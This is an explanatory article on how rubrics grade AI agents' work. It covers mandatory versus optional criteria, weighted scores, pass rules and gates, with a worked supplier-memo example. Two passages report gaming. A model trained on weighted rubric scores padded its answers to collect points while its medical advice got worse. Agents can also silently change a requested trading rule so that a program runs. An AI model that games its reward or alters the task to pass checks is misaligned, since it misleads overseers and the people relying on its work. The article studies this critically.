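# Mandatory and optional rubric criteria: telling adequate from excellent work by AI agents

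## How rubrics grade AI agents, and what an average score leaves out

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots like ChatGPT, that can use tools such as a web browser, a file editor or a command line. Given a task in ordinary language, it works through many steps, mostly unsupervised, to produce something like a research report, a piece of software or a two-page memo. Evaluators often grade the result with a rubric, which is a list of requirements, called criteria, written for that one task. Some rubrics separate mandatory criteria, which an output must meet to be good enough to use, from optional criteria, which only make a usable output better.

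The tasks that agents are graded on can be quite involved. *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that professionals in healthcare and finance wrote from their own experience. In one task, a fund administrator has a new client waiting for its first reports. The agent must review 13 files and write a short memo saying whether anything should stop the reports from going out today. Someone has entered a share price as rand when the screen showed it in South African cents, so a holding worth about $260,000 looks like one worth $26 million. The request gives no hint of this. The agent has to find the error among the price files, broker quotes and emails, work out how large it is, and tell the reader to hold the reports. It cannot ask anyone for clarification.

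### Why there is no answer key

Many tests of language models are easy to mark. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark that set out the split between mandatory and optional criteria for research agents, gives the example of a question asking which material has a certain band gap and dislocation density. The answer is gallium nitride, and a few lines of code can check for it.

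Such code can't mark a memo, because two good memos on the same question may not share a single sentence. They can differ in length, order and emphasis, or even in what they recommend if the case is close. Comparing a memo with a model answer mostly measures how similar the two are. Checking only the conclusion is not much better, because if the memo has to choose between two suppliers, a random guess is right half the time.

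The reasoning behind an answer also matters, and it can depend on several documents. *WorkFactory* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for generating practice tasks for agents, gives the example of choosing a supplier. The agent may have to convert a demand forecast into shipment quantities before it can tell which of a vendor's price tiers applies, and a summary elsewhere in the files may show a discount that doesn't apply to those quantities. An agent that accepts the discount without checking could still name the right supplier but report the wrong costs.

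A grader could read an agent's whole output and give it one mark out of ten. Teachers have long graded this way, and rubrics come from education. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, calls this single overall mark "holistic". With an "analytic" rubric, the grader gives separate marks for a few qualities, such as accuracy and clarity. An "atomic" rubric breaks the task into small statements that are either true of the output or not, so the grader decides only whether the output has something, not how much of it. Rubrics for agents tend to be closer to atomic because nobody can see from a single mark of 6 out of 10 what went wrong.

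### Criteria, weights and the judge

The rubric for the fund memo has 20 criteria. One is that the memo puts the overstatement at about $25.7 million, with anything from $25.5 million to $25.9 million acceptable. Another is that it recommends holding the reports until someone has corrected the price. Some criteria are prohibitions. For example, the memo must not treat a stock split, which the files handle correctly, as a reason to withhold anything. This rubric is relatively short, since the median DAYJOB rubric has 47.5 criteria in healthcare and 57.5 in finance.

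Most grading schemes give each criterion a weight, the number of points it is worth, based on its importance. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), a benchmark of investment-banking tasks, experienced bankers write the rubrics and give 1 point to a nice-to-have criterion, 3 to a minor one, 5 to a major one and 10 to a critical one.

A judge then decides which criteria the output meets. The judge can be a person, but grading dozens of agents on thousands of criteria would take a lot of human work, so evaluators usually use a second language model. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source grading tool, gives the judge each criterion in a separate call so that a good impression on one point does not influence the next verdict. The DAYJOB judge sees all the criteria in one session, but it is itself an agent. It opens the files that the first agent produced, recalculates figures where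 necessary and cites evidence for each verdict. If the first agent claims in its closing message that a spreadsheet contains something, the judge must check the spreadsheet.

A score depends on the judge, because judges make mistakes and disagree. When Rao and Callison-Burch had two models apply 931 criteria to reports from three research systems, the models' verdicts matched 78.5% of the time.

The usual way to turn the verdicts into one number is the weighted score:

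**S = (w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ) / W₊**

Here n is the number of criteria and wᵢ is the weight of criterion i. The verdict mᵢ is 1 if the judge finds that criterion met and 0 if not (Sharma and colleagues also try a half mark for criteria that are partly met). W₊ is the sum of the positive weights, which is the most points an output can earn.

The formula specifies "positive weights" because weights can also be negative. A rubric can describe an error, such as "quotes a price that appears in none of the files", and give it a weight of −3. An output that makes the error "meets" that criterion and loses 3 points. If it had earned 15 of 25 possible points, its score drops from 60% to 48%. If errors push the total below zero, Autorubric reports zero. DAYJOB instead words the criterion as a prohibition ("Does not…"), so an output that avoids the error gets credit.

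### Mandatory and optional

A criterion's weight sets how many points it is worth. Whether it is mandatory or optional determines if points earned elsewhere can make up for missing it. For Sharma and colleagues, mandatory criteria set the minimum for a valid response, and optional ones separate strong responses from sufficient ones. An output is therefore adequate if it meets every mandatory criterion and inadequate if it misses even one, however many optional criteria it meets.

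A large weight does not make a criterion mandatory, though the two are easy to confuse because mandatory criteria usually carry the larger weights. In a weighted sum, points lost on a 5-point criterion can be offset by points from other criteria.

### Three memos about two suppliers

Suppose a small manufacturer has to choose between two suppliers of a motor part and asks an agent for a memo comparing them. The agent is given a folder containing both quotations, a demand forecast, a budget and some emails. One supplier promises delivery in four weeks in its quotation but says ten weeks in a later email.

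The rubric has three mandatory criteria, worth 5 points each:

- the memo gives the correct prices for both suppliers;
- it notices the conflict over the delivery date;
- its recommendation fits the budget.

Five optional criteria are worth 2 points each: a short summary at the top, a side-by-side table, an estimate of how costs would change if demand rises, a list of questions for the suppliers, and next steps with dates. The whole rubric is worth 25 points.

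Three agents attempt the task. Agent A writes a plain page that gets the prices right, points out the delivery conflict and recommends an order the firm can afford, but it has no summary, table or other extras. Agent B writes a polished document with correct prices and all five extras, but it misses the delivery conflict and recommends an order that exceeds the budget. Agent C's memo is as polished as B's and stays within the budget, but also misses the delivery conflict.

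| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct prices (5) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Delivery conflict noticed (5) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Recommendation fits the budget (5) | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Five optional criteria (2 each) | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| **Points out of 25** | **15** | **15** | **20** |
| **Weighted score** | **60%** | **60%** | **80%** |
| **Adequate?** | **yes** | **no** | **no** |

Only A's memo is adequate, yet it scores the same as B's and 20 points lower than C's. A manager could act on A's memo but would be unwise to act on B's, and one who relies on C's may wait six weeks longer for parts than the production plan allows.

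The weighted score is an average of the verdicts in which heavier criteria count for more, so meeting some criteria can offset failing others. The optional criteria are worth 10 points together. B loses 10 points by missing two mandatory criteria, so it ties with A. C loses only 5 by missing one, so it finishes 5 points ahead of A. In general, an output that fails one mandatory criterion and meets everything else will outscore one that meets only the mandatory criteria whenever the optional criteria together are worth more than the criterion it failed.

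More testing does not help, because if each agent wrote a hundred memos and did just as well every time, the averages would still be 60%, 60% and 80%. We would only be more confident in them. Dropping the weights and simply counting criteria makes the problem worse. A then scores 37.5% (3 of 8 criteria), B 75% (6 of 8) and C 87.5% (7 of 8).

The obvious fix is to give the mandatory criteria more weight. That works here if each is worth more than 10 points, since C's extras can then no longer make up for its omission. It gets harder as rubrics grow. A critical criterion in BankerToolBench is worth ten times as much as a nice-to-have one, so eleven nice-to-haves outweigh it, and the average rubric there has 150 criteria.

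### Whether this happens outside the example

The supplier memo is a mild case because its rubric has only eight criteria. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) calculated how much of the score an output keeps if it fails only the essential criterion that carries the fewest points. For the supplier memo, that figure is 80%, which is agent C's score. Across 60 rubrics that human experts had written for two well-known agent benchmarks, it averaged 95%. In 10 of the 48 rubrics where a comparison was possible, the less essential criteria tended to carry more points. A language model playing five expert personas decided which criteria were essential, so individual verdicts are open to argument. The 95% average is less disputable, because almost any single criterion in a long rubric accounts for a small share of the total.

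In the fund memo, for example, an agent can find the $25.7 million error and then advise releasing the reports as soon as someone confirms which currency unit the screen used, without waiting for a corrected price. Finley and colleagues point out that such a memo can fail just one of the 20 criteria. It would then score 95%, even though its advice would let the wrong figure go out to the client. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, makes the same complaint about software that reads invoices and bank statements, where a strong overall score can hide errors in the amounts or a lost minus sign.

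Developers also use rubric scores to train models, rewarding outputs that score higher, and this readily teaches models to collect easy points. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained a small model on medical questions with a weighted sum as the reward. Its score on the ordinary rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians, which tested whether the answer got the main decision right for the patient, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. To the message "My baby has a fever" the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

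The same researchers tested for the incentive directly by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and rescoring them. Naming one more concrete item, without analyzing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key piece of advice lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changes it.

Adding up the points causes some of the damage, and the criteria themselves may also contribute, but how much each contributes is less clear. When the researchers kept the wording of every criterion but gave credit only for whole groups of criteria, they recovered about a third of the loss. The scores also come from a language-model judge, not clinicians. When that judge and a model from another developer compared the medical answers without a rubric, both preferred the untrained version, the judge in about two-thirds of pairs and the other model in nearly every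 pair.

The weighted score is still useful. C's memo contains more than A's, and a manager who already knew about the delivery date might well prefer it. But the score combines two facts, whether the memo is adequate and how much it offers beyond that. Sharma and colleagues use the same figure as the example, noting that a 60% score can mean dangerous gaps in the core requirements or just a lack of polish.

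Two questions remain. The first is how to place agents between adequate and excellent when A meets only the minimum, while C has all the extras but falls short of the minimum. The second is whether a deployer, the person or firm deciding whether to put an agent to work, needs to know how often its output is adequate or how good it is on average.

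## What makes a requirement mandatory

In the supplier example, only agent A's memo was adequate, but that result depended on how the rubric's writer had sorted the eight criteria into mandatory and optional. A's memo would also have failed if the side-by-side table had been mandatory, and C's would have passed if the delivery conflict had been optional. Comparing agents on the mandatory criteria therefore requires a defensible way to decide which criteria are mandatory.

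### Four properties that resemble it

A criterion's weight does not determine whether it is mandatory. In *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build financial spreadsheets, accurate final calculations are worth 10.36% of the score and the right file extension, .xlsx, is worth 0.08%. But a client whose software opens only .xlsx files cannot use a spreadsheet in another format, however accurate it is.

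A criterion's weight also depends on how the rubric is divided. Each category in MBABench-2.0 has a fixed share of the score, so splitting a category into twice as many criteria would roughly halve the weight of each, even though the client would need each one just as much. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) points out that overlapping criteria give credit for the same thing more than once, so a property can also gain weight by accident. Some heavily weighted criteria are optional by design. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,100 legal and financial tasks, let experts give up to 7 points out of 10 to a criterion that an acceptable response can lack.

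An explicit request doesn't make something mandatory either. A manager may ask for a table but be able to decide without one. The same manager won't ask the agent to point out the delivery conflict, because they don't know about it.

Mandatory criteria are often hard to meet. *The AI Consumer Index (ACE)* (2025), a benchmark of everyday tasks from the company Mercor, tested ten models in late 2025 on tasks that included shopping requests. The models scored between 68% and 82% on criteria about how many products to recommend, but between −28% and 23% on criteria about price, where an invented price counts as minus one. A buyer with a fixed budget still needs the right price. A short summary at the top of a memo is usually optional, even though any current model can easily write one.

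A real prohibition is a mandatory criterion stated negatively. "Must not recommend an order above the budget" fails the same memos as "the recommendation fits the budget". But many negative criteria in rubrics only lower the score. Akyürek and colleagues give the example of a response that discusses Section 355 of the US tax code when the section is irrelevant, though a client can skip that paragraph. Their scale for errors runs from minor tangents (−1 to −3) to errors that make a response invalid or harmful (−8 to −10), and an adequate response must avoid only the latter.

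### Three tests, and where they break

The most natural test of a mandatory requirement is whether a competent recipient would reject work that lacks it. Akyürek and colleagues use roughly this test for their top level, "Critically Important", which covers the criteria a response must meet to address the question adequately. *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning, uses its top level for criteria without which a response is "fundamentally flawed or incomplete".

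This test works for defects the recipient can see, but the manager who reads C's memo will accept it, because nothing in it hints at the email about ten weeks. The test therefore has to assume a recipient who has read all the files, even though people usually delegate a task to avoid reading them.

Competent recipients can also disagree. For *A novel evaluation tool for combat trauma simulation* (2026), Weber, Teuber and colleagues asked seven military and seven civilian experts to agree on a checklist for grading medical teams. The two groups initially disagreed about immobilizing the neck, checking for nerve damage and giving fluids. Weber and colleagues attribute such differences largely to the injuries, resources and working conditions each group is used to, so each may have been right about its own setting. One solution is to specify the setting in the criterion. The finished checklist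 expects civilian teams to give 1 gram of a drug against bleeding and military teams to give 2 grams.

A different test is whether leaving the item out leads to a harm that someone can name. Leaving out the delivery conflict leads to six weeks without parts, while leaving out the table adds a few minutes of reading. A similar rule has long applied to internet standards, the documents that let different companies' software work together. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997), usually known as RFC 2119, tells writers to use the word MUST sparingly, and only where systems need it to work together or where it limits behavior that could cause harm, not to impose a method. KWBench, a benchmark covered later, similarly derives its mandatory criteria from mistakes that agents are expected to make.

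One can imagine some harm from almost any omission. A busy director, for example, might miss the recommendation because the memo has no summary. A test based on harm therefore needs a threshold for how likely and how serious the harm must be, and setting it takes judgment. Work can also be useless without hurting anyone. If an agent answers a request for two laptops with a history of computer games, it wastes only a few minutes of someone's time, but the answer is still clearly inadequate. Bradner's rule covers this case because it includes failure to function as well as harm, and rubric writers need to include both too.

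It also helps to ask whether every acceptable answer must meet the criterion. This catches criteria that describe one good solution rather than the task. Aich and colleagues give the example of Python code that reads a CSV file. A sound rubric requires the code to read the file correctly but not to use a particular library, because more than one works.

This last test is somewhat circular, since listing the acceptable answers requires already knowing what makes an answer acceptable. It also admits trivial requirements, such as using the word "supplier", which probably appears in every acceptable supplier memo. And it can exclude something necessary when there are several ways to provide it. An agent that finds two delivery dates might point out the conflict, or plan for the later date and explain why, so neither step is in every acceptable memo. The rubric writer has to state the requirement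 more generally, for instance that the memo must not rely on the four-week date without checking it.

None of these tests settles a hard case alone. Harm, including failure to do the job, is the best guide to whether an item should be mandatory, while the range of acceptable answers helps most in deciding how to word it. Harm is too great when a well-informed recipient would not put up with it.

### What users expect but don't say

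*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 77 everyday tasks on the live web, has grading criteria for both what the user asked for and what the user would reasonably expect without asking. For example, someone moving from Florida to Minnesota would need advice on preparing for cold weather, which anyone who knows both states could infer from the request. The criteria exclude private preferences that the user never expressed. At least three people worked on each task and had to reach consensus at every step.

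The advice about winter is therefore expected, but it isn't usually mandatory. A plan that covers housing, movers and paperwork is still usable without it, and most people would find out about coats on their own. If the family is driving north in January, though, leaving it out could be dangerous, so it becomes mandatory. Huang and colleagues don't label criteria as mandatory or optional, so their example shows only that a rubric should cover the need.

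In another of their tasks, a user wants to buy a small cabin near Asheville, North Carolina, to rent out for short stays, and asks for a quick check of the market. The user doesn't ask about local rules but needs to know them, because the plan fails if they forbid renting out a whole home for short stays, however good the market is. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, working at its highest effort setting, wrote that the property must be legally eligible but did not look up the rules.

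Agents often miss needs that the user hasn't stated. Huang and colleagues split each deliverable into components, such as a table or a text file, and recorded a deduction whenever a component fell short of full marks. They found 16.5 deductions for unstated needs per 100 components among four high-scoring agents, and 22.3 among six cheap ones. In slightly more than half of the high-scoring agents' cases, the agent had looked into the need but left the result out of its files or put it where the user was unlikely to notice. Many of these omissions may be minor, since 72% of all deductions in that group took off a single point on a five-point scale.

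Mercor handled the problem differently in ACE. Its experts first wrote very simple requests, and the models regularly left out things the experts expected, such as prices and links. Mercor decided it would be unfair to penalize these omissions, so it added a sentence to most requests spelling out the expectations. This is fairer to the models, but the test no longer covers the skill of inferring unstated expectations. The ACE paper concedes that real users don't write out every expectation.

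### Nine criteria and one hurdle

One of ACE's public tasks shows how hard it can be to sort criteria into mandatory and optional. A man in Halifax, Canada, wants to help his brother replace a broken computer so they can keep playing Total War: WARHAMMER 2 together online. He asks for two laptop models that run the game without lag and have at least 512 GB of storage, and their budget is $800 after tax. The rubric has nine criteria, and one of them is a "hurdle", ACE's term for a criterion that a response must pass before it can earn any points. The last column below applies the harm test and is not part of ACE.

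| Criterion | Did the user ask for it? | Hurdle? | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two laptops | yes | no | less choice |
| Price of CAD $800 or less | yes | **yes** | the brothers can't afford it |
| Powerful enough graphics card | implied | no | the game lags |
| Fast enough processor | implied | no | the game lags |
| Link to buy each laptop | no | no | the user has to search |
| At least 8 GB of memory | implied | no | the game may lag |
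| Supports DirectX 11 (graphics software) | implied | no | the game may not run |
| 64-bit Windows 7 or later | implied | no | the game may not run |
| At least 512 GB of storage | yes | no | less room for games |

A laptop with 256 GB of storage is inadequate because the user asked for "at least" 512 GB, which sets a limit rather than a preference. A shop assistant who brought out a 256 GB model would have to take it back. The requirement is mandatory even though missing it would do only modest harm, since the brothers could probably still play. The one exception is when nothing with 512 GB fits the budget, in which case an agent that explains this and offers the nearest match has done its job. The graphics card requirement is even more clearly mandatory, since playing this game is the reason for buying the laptop.

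Suppose an agent recommends two $700 laptops that are too weak for the game but meet the other eight criteria, including the mandatory one on price. It scores 8 out of 9, or 89%. If it also claims, with no support from its sources, that the graphics cards are good enough, the failed criterion counts as −1 and the score drops to 78%. Another agent that finds two laptops that are ideal except for their $810 price scores zero. The price criterion also leaves out the words "after tax" from the request, so a $799 laptop meets it even though the brothers would pay more than $800.

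According to the ACE paper, hurdles capture the core goal of a request, such as returning the right kind of product or solving a repair problem. Without them, a mostly irrelevant response could collect points for meeting one narrow requirement, like naming any item under $50. *Introducing the AI Consumer Index* (Foody, 2025), a post by Mercor's chief executive, gives the same reason and adds that every rubric has at least one hurdle. Hurdles are meant to stop models from gaming the score, which takes far fewer criteria than defining adequate work does. In the laptop task, though, the hurdle is itself a price limit, which any two cheap laptops would meet.

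On average, a task in ACE has 1.32 hurdles among 7.25 criteria. Home repair and craft tasks have the most criteria, 10.71, and the fewest hurdles, 1.01. The usual hurdle in these tasks is offering a solution at all, so few hurdles can be safety warnings. The ten models met between 31% and 58% of the criteria that called for such warnings, and in most of these tasks an answer without the warning would lose about a tenth of the score. The harm test would make the warning mandatory for a dangerous repair.

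### Must, should and may

Most labeling schemes have more than two levels. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on medical and scientific questions using rubrics whose criteria were labeled Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall (a common mistake or omission).

| | Cannot do without | In between | Nice to have | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradner | MUST | SHOULD | MAY | MUST NOT, SHOULD NOT |
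| Gunjal and colleagues | Essential | Important | Optional | Pitfall |
| Akyürek and colleagues | Critically Important (8 to 10) | Important (4 to 7) | Slightly Important (1 to 3) | −1 to −10 |
| *MoReBench* | +3 | +2 | +1 | −1 to −3 |

The middle levels differ more than they appear to in the table. Bradner's SHOULD is binding by default, and a software developer may ignore it only for a valid reason and after weighing the consequences. An Important criterion in the rubric schemes is never binding, so an output that ignores it for no reason just gets a lower score. A rubric with only two levels can still express a SHOULD by including the exception, as in "recommends one of the two suppliers, or explains why neither is acceptable".

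Writers can also use the middle level to avoid a decision. The Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG, 2025), which approves internet standards, observed that writers' use of these words had become "less crisp" over the years. It told them not to choose SHOULD just to avoid committing to MUST, and to explain what goes wrong if a reader ignores the advice. Rubric writers could likewise record the expected harm next to each mandatory criterion, so that reviewers have a specific claim to dispute.

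A label matters only if the scoring rule enforces it. In the medical instructions that Gunjal and colleagues used, a response that misses an Essential criterion is "invalid". But their weighted-sum method gives 1.0 point for meeting an Essential criterion, 0.7 for an Important one, 0.3 for an Optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. One of their questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. Its rubric has two Essential criteria, three Important ones, one Optional one and one pitfall, worth 5.3 points in all. A response that never recommends a dose misses an Essential criterion, but if it meets all the others, it still gets 4.3 points, or 81%.

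The other Essential criterion in that rubric requires the response to apply a particular formula. A doctor who recommends the right dose without writing out the formula has still answered the question, so this criterion should probably be optional.

The labels made little difference in training. When Gunjal and colleagues removed them, the trained model scored 38.8% on a set of health conversations, compared with 37.2% with the full rubrics and 34.9% with only the Essential criteria. The test scored answers by adding up points, so these results don't show whether the labels identify adequate answers. They do suggest that training with optional criteria as well as essential ones improves a model more than training with essential ones alone.

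### Who decides, and how far experts agree

Gunjal and colleagues had language models write and label the criteria, working from a reference answer to each question. The models marked about 31% of the medical criteria and 28% of the scientific ones as Essential, a little over two per question. In ACE, hurdles make up about 18% of the criteria. Its tasks came from 47 people with relevant experience, including chefs, personal shoppers and tradespeople. The gap is partly due to the different subjects and partly due to the different purposes of the labels.

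Leaving the whole rubric to a model is risky. In *RubricBench* (2026), people picking the better of two responses were right 92% of the time with human-written rubrics and 61% with rubrics written by a version of Google's Gemini, where guessing would give 50%. Giving the model a good reference answer may close much of the gap. In one of Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, training with model-written rubrics worked about as well as training with human ones if the rubric-writing model was given such an answer, and less well if it wasn't.

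In PRBench, human experts assign each criterion one of six levels, then pick a weight within that level's range. An independent expert later reviewed the rubrics and agreed with 93.9% of the criteria, but the review assessed whether each criterion was clear and valid, not whether it was critical. Two lawyers could agree that a memo should cite a certain case and still disagree about whether a memo without it is worthless.

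The trauma checklist is better evidence on importance. Weber and colleagues' 14 experts gave each item between 1 and 30 points, saw the group's anonymous ratings and revised their own. They needed five rounds over 120 days to settle 35 items. So experts from different backgrounds can reach agreement, but few benchmark makers would repeat such a long process for hundreds of tasks. The experts were also setting weights, and they reached agreement by seeing each other's ratings, so the result doesn't show how many of them would have picked the same mandatory items independently.

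A method from job testing asks that question directly. In 1975 the psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed having each member of an expert panel say whether an item is essential, and then computing a content validity ratio:

**CVR = (nₑ − N/2) / (N/2)**

N is the number of experts and nₑ is the number who answer "essential". The ratio is 1 if all of them do, 0 if exactly half do and −1 if none do. With five experts, three "essential" votes give a ratio of 0.2 and four give 0.6.

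Aich and colleagues used this ratio with their panel of five simulated experts, but it did little to separate the criteria. Those that most of the panel voted essential carried 83.5% of the points on average, and in 12 of the 60 rubrics every criterion got the same ratio. Perhaps the human writers had included few optional criteria, or perhaps five experts simulated by one model agree too readily. A panel of human experts voting separately on the same criteria would settle this, and it would cost less than five rounds of negotiation.

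### Too many mandatory criteria, or too few

A rubric with too many mandatory criteria fails good work. The zero for two ideal laptops at $810 is arguably an example, since the brothers might well have found another $10. More often, good work fails because a criterion is what Aich and colleagues call "rigid", meaning stricter or narrower than the task. If the rubric for the CSV task made one library mandatory, it would fail every correct program that used another. Models that review rubrics can add to the problem because they tend to make criteria stricter.

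A rubric with too few mandatory criteria passes bad work, such as the laptops that scored 89% but can't run the game. Sometimes the necessary criterion is labelled optional, and sometimes it is missing. In an example from Aich and colleagues, the task is to write a 200-word email with a subject line, but the rubric covers only tone, grammar and spelling. An email of any length with no subject line could get full marks.

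Excess strictness is easier to find than missing criteria. When Aich and colleagues made half the criteria in each rubric needlessly rigid, the simulated panel's average content validity ratio fell by 0.87 on rubrics for office work and by 0.42 on rubrics for technical computer tasks. When they deleted half the criteria instead, the ratio did not change significantly, because the panel voted only on the remaining criteria, which were as essential as before.

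Finding a missing criterion requires starting from the work itself. For EverydayBench, Huang and colleagues tested their rubrics on good and bad sample outputs and revised them until valid alternatives passed and known failures lost points. A bad output that passes is a sign of a missing or mislabeled criterion, but this test catches only the mistakes that someone thought to include in the samples.

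## Rules for combining mandatory and optional criteria

A scoring rule can enforce mandatory criteria in several ways, and the choice of rule determines how the three supplier memos rank. With the same verdicts from the judge, agent A can finish first, last or tied with both other agents.

### Compensatory and conjunctive rules

Examiners face the same choice when a test has several parts. In educational measurement, a rule is compensatory if strength in one part can offset weakness in another. For example, a student who does badly in history can still graduate on a good overall average. A rule is conjunctive if the candidate must reach a minimum in every part. Driving tests usually work this way, so a candidate with a perfect written score still fails for running a red light in the road test.

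Applied to rubrics, the two rules are:

**Compensatory: pass if S ≥ c**

**Conjunctive: pass if mᵢ = 1 for every mandatory criterion i**

As before, S is the weighted score and mᵢ is the verdict on criterion i. The evaluator chooses the cut-off c. With a cut-off of 70%, only agent C passes under the compensatory rule, while only agent A passes under the conjunctive rule. Lowering the cut-off to 60% makes all three agents pass under the compensatory rule. No cut-off under that rule can pass A and fail C, because C has the higher score.

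*BankerToolBench* allows a comparison of the two rules on the same work. Bankers reviewed every 10-point "critical" criterion to make sure that failing it would make a deliverable unacceptable to show a client, so these criteria are mandatory in practice. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a model from early 2026 and the best of the nine tested, met all of them on 2% of the 100 tasks, and no other model did so on more than 1%. The benchmark also has a compensatory rule, which passes work with a weighted score of at least 80%. GPT-5.4 passed 16% of the tasks under that rule, so most of its passing work must have failed at least one critical criterion.

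The researchers chose 80% because, in 172 evaluations of deliverables by 21 bankers, that cut-off best predicted a rating of "needs light edits" or better. Work above 80% was 3.35 times as likely to get such a rating as work below it. A deliverable was 3.68 times as likely to get a favorable rating from one banker if another banker had rated it favorably. The 3.35 figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the cut-off and measured it on the same ratings. Bankers also miss things when they review work. In a related comparison, many acknowledged that they had forgotten to check whether key spreadsheet values came from formulas or were typed in, which is a critical requirement in their field.

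The two rules also measure different things. A wrong figure on one slide may take a minute to correct, so the deliverable needs only light edits, but the bank can't send it until someone finds the error.

Some pass rules mix the two approaches. In MBABench-2.0, a workbook fails if its final calculations are wrong (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, 2026). The benchmark sorts all 129 criteria into four levels of importance. A passing workbook can have at most one violation at the top level ("ultra important") and two, three and two at the successive lower levels. These violations are allowed because the judge sometimes marks a satisfied criterion as violated.

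In one task, agents had to model a company's finances day by day for ten years. Only one agent, running on Anthropic's Fable 5.1, answered all 130 questions correctly. Its workbook still failed because it broke two ultra important criteria, though breaking either one alone would not have failed it. The financial model couldn't be moved to other dates without manual editing, and it broke down when key inputs changed substantially.

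The same rule makes minor criteria collectively mandatory, since three lapses among the 24 "not absolutely crucial" ones fail an otherwise perfect workbook. The best agent met this standard on 16% of the 101 tasks. The weighted score, by contrast, is too lenient. Poeltl and colleagues estimate that an agent that returned the input workbook unchanged would score around 50%, because so many of the criteria concern structure and format.

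Adequacy can also depend on several kinds of evidence. *Reliable Before Profitable* (Mao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that turn a written trading strategy into a working program. Its benchmark, FinRelBench, checks whether the program runs, whether it follows the requested rules, and whether records of the run show the required behavior. A successful run is weak evidence of adequacy because an agent can fix a crash by changing the trading rule. The program then works, and may even show a profit on past data, but follows a strategy nobody asked for. Mao and colleagues' own system succeeded on 88 of the 97 tasks, compared with 72 to 82 for the other systems they tested.

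### How heavy mandatory criteria would have to be

An evaluator who wants to keep a single weighted score could weight the mandatory criteria heavily enough that no inadequate output outscores an adequate one. Two extreme cases show how much weight they need. Let T be the total points for mandatory criteria, E the total for optional ones, and w the points for the lightest mandatory criterion.

The lowest-scoring adequate output meets every mandatory criterion and nothing else, so it earns T points. The highest-scoring inadequate output misses only the lightest mandatory criterion and meets everything else, so it earns T − w + E. The adequate output wins if T > T − w + E, which simplifies to:

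**w > E**

Each mandatory criterion must therefore be worth more than all the optional criteria together, which is why the supplier rubric's threshold is 10 points. If each mandatory criterion is worth 11, the rubric has 43 points. A earns 33 (77%), C earns 32 (74%) and B earns 21 (49%). If the rubric also deducts points for optional errors, w must exceed E plus all possible deductions, because an adequate output might contain every one of those errors.

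With weights like these, a cut-off can give the same result as a conjunctive rule: a memo is adequate only if it scores at least 33 points, and every memo that does is adequate. But the cut-off depends on the rubric, so an evaluator would have to calculate a new one for each task.

*BankerToolBench* falls far short of the condition. One of its 10-point critical criteria would outweigh all the less important ones combined only if those totaled at most 9 points, so there could be at most nine of them, even at 1 point each. In an average rubric of 150 criteria, at least 141 would have to be critical.

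Heavier weights would fix the ranking, but they would leave the optional criteria with little effect on the score. Suppose a rubric had 30 critical criteria and 120 optional ones worth 1 point each. Each critical criterion would need at least 121 points to outweigh all the optional ones combined, and the optional criteria together would then decide only about 3% of the score. For this reason, several benchmarks treat mandatory criteria separately instead of giving them larger weights.

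### Gates

The strictest treatment is a gate, which sets the whole score to zero if a mandatory criterion fails. Maloo (2026), in *KWBench*, uses one to grade professional tasks in which the obvious approach is the wrong one. Each rubric has five mandatory criteria, five "good-to-have" ones and five "ideal" ones, and the score is:

**0, if any mandatory criterion fails**

**0.40 + 0.35g + 0.25i, otherwise**

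Here g is the share of good-to-have criteria that the output meets, and i is the share of ideal ones. Each good-to-have criterion adds 0.07 and each ideal one adds 0.05. An output that meets only the mandatory criteria gets 0.40, and one that meets every criterion gets 1. The supplier rubric has only one kind of optional criterion, but this doesn't affect the scores here. A meets every mandatory criterion and no optional one, so it scores 0.40, while B and C score zero.

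Maloo justifies the gate with cases in which one mistake ruins the whole document. In one task, a manager needs a performance improvement plan, which sets out what a struggling employee must do to keep the job. This employee has already sued a former employer for wrongful termination, so the plan may end up as evidence in court. If one of its goals depends on feedback from colleagues, the employee can argue that they conspired against him. As Maloo puts it, "the plaintiff only needs one opening," so the other goals don't make up for the flawed one, however well written they are.

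In much professional work, a single omission does less harm. C's memo would be fine if someone added a sentence about the delivery date, yet a zero scores it the same as a blank page. The case for the gate is that the manager can't know the sentence is missing. A zero is harder to defend when the reader can easily see and correct the defect. ACE's hurdles also reduce the score to zero, but they cover far fewer criteria.

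Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DeliverBench*, combine a gate with an ordinary weighted score. Their benchmark has 11 long projects, such as refinancing a company, in which agents build on their own earlier files as new material and client feedback arrive. Criteria carry weights from 1 to 10, or from −1 to −10 for errors. "Fatal gates" carry no weight at all:

**0, if a fatal gate is triggered**

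**100 × S, otherwise, with results below zero raised to zero**

Fatal gates carry no weight, so if the supplier rubric turned its three mandatory criteria into gates, only the optional extras would earn points. A would pass every gate but still score zero, the same as B and C. The rubric has to keep the mandatory criteria as weighted items and also add the gates, so that A scores 60 and the others score zero.

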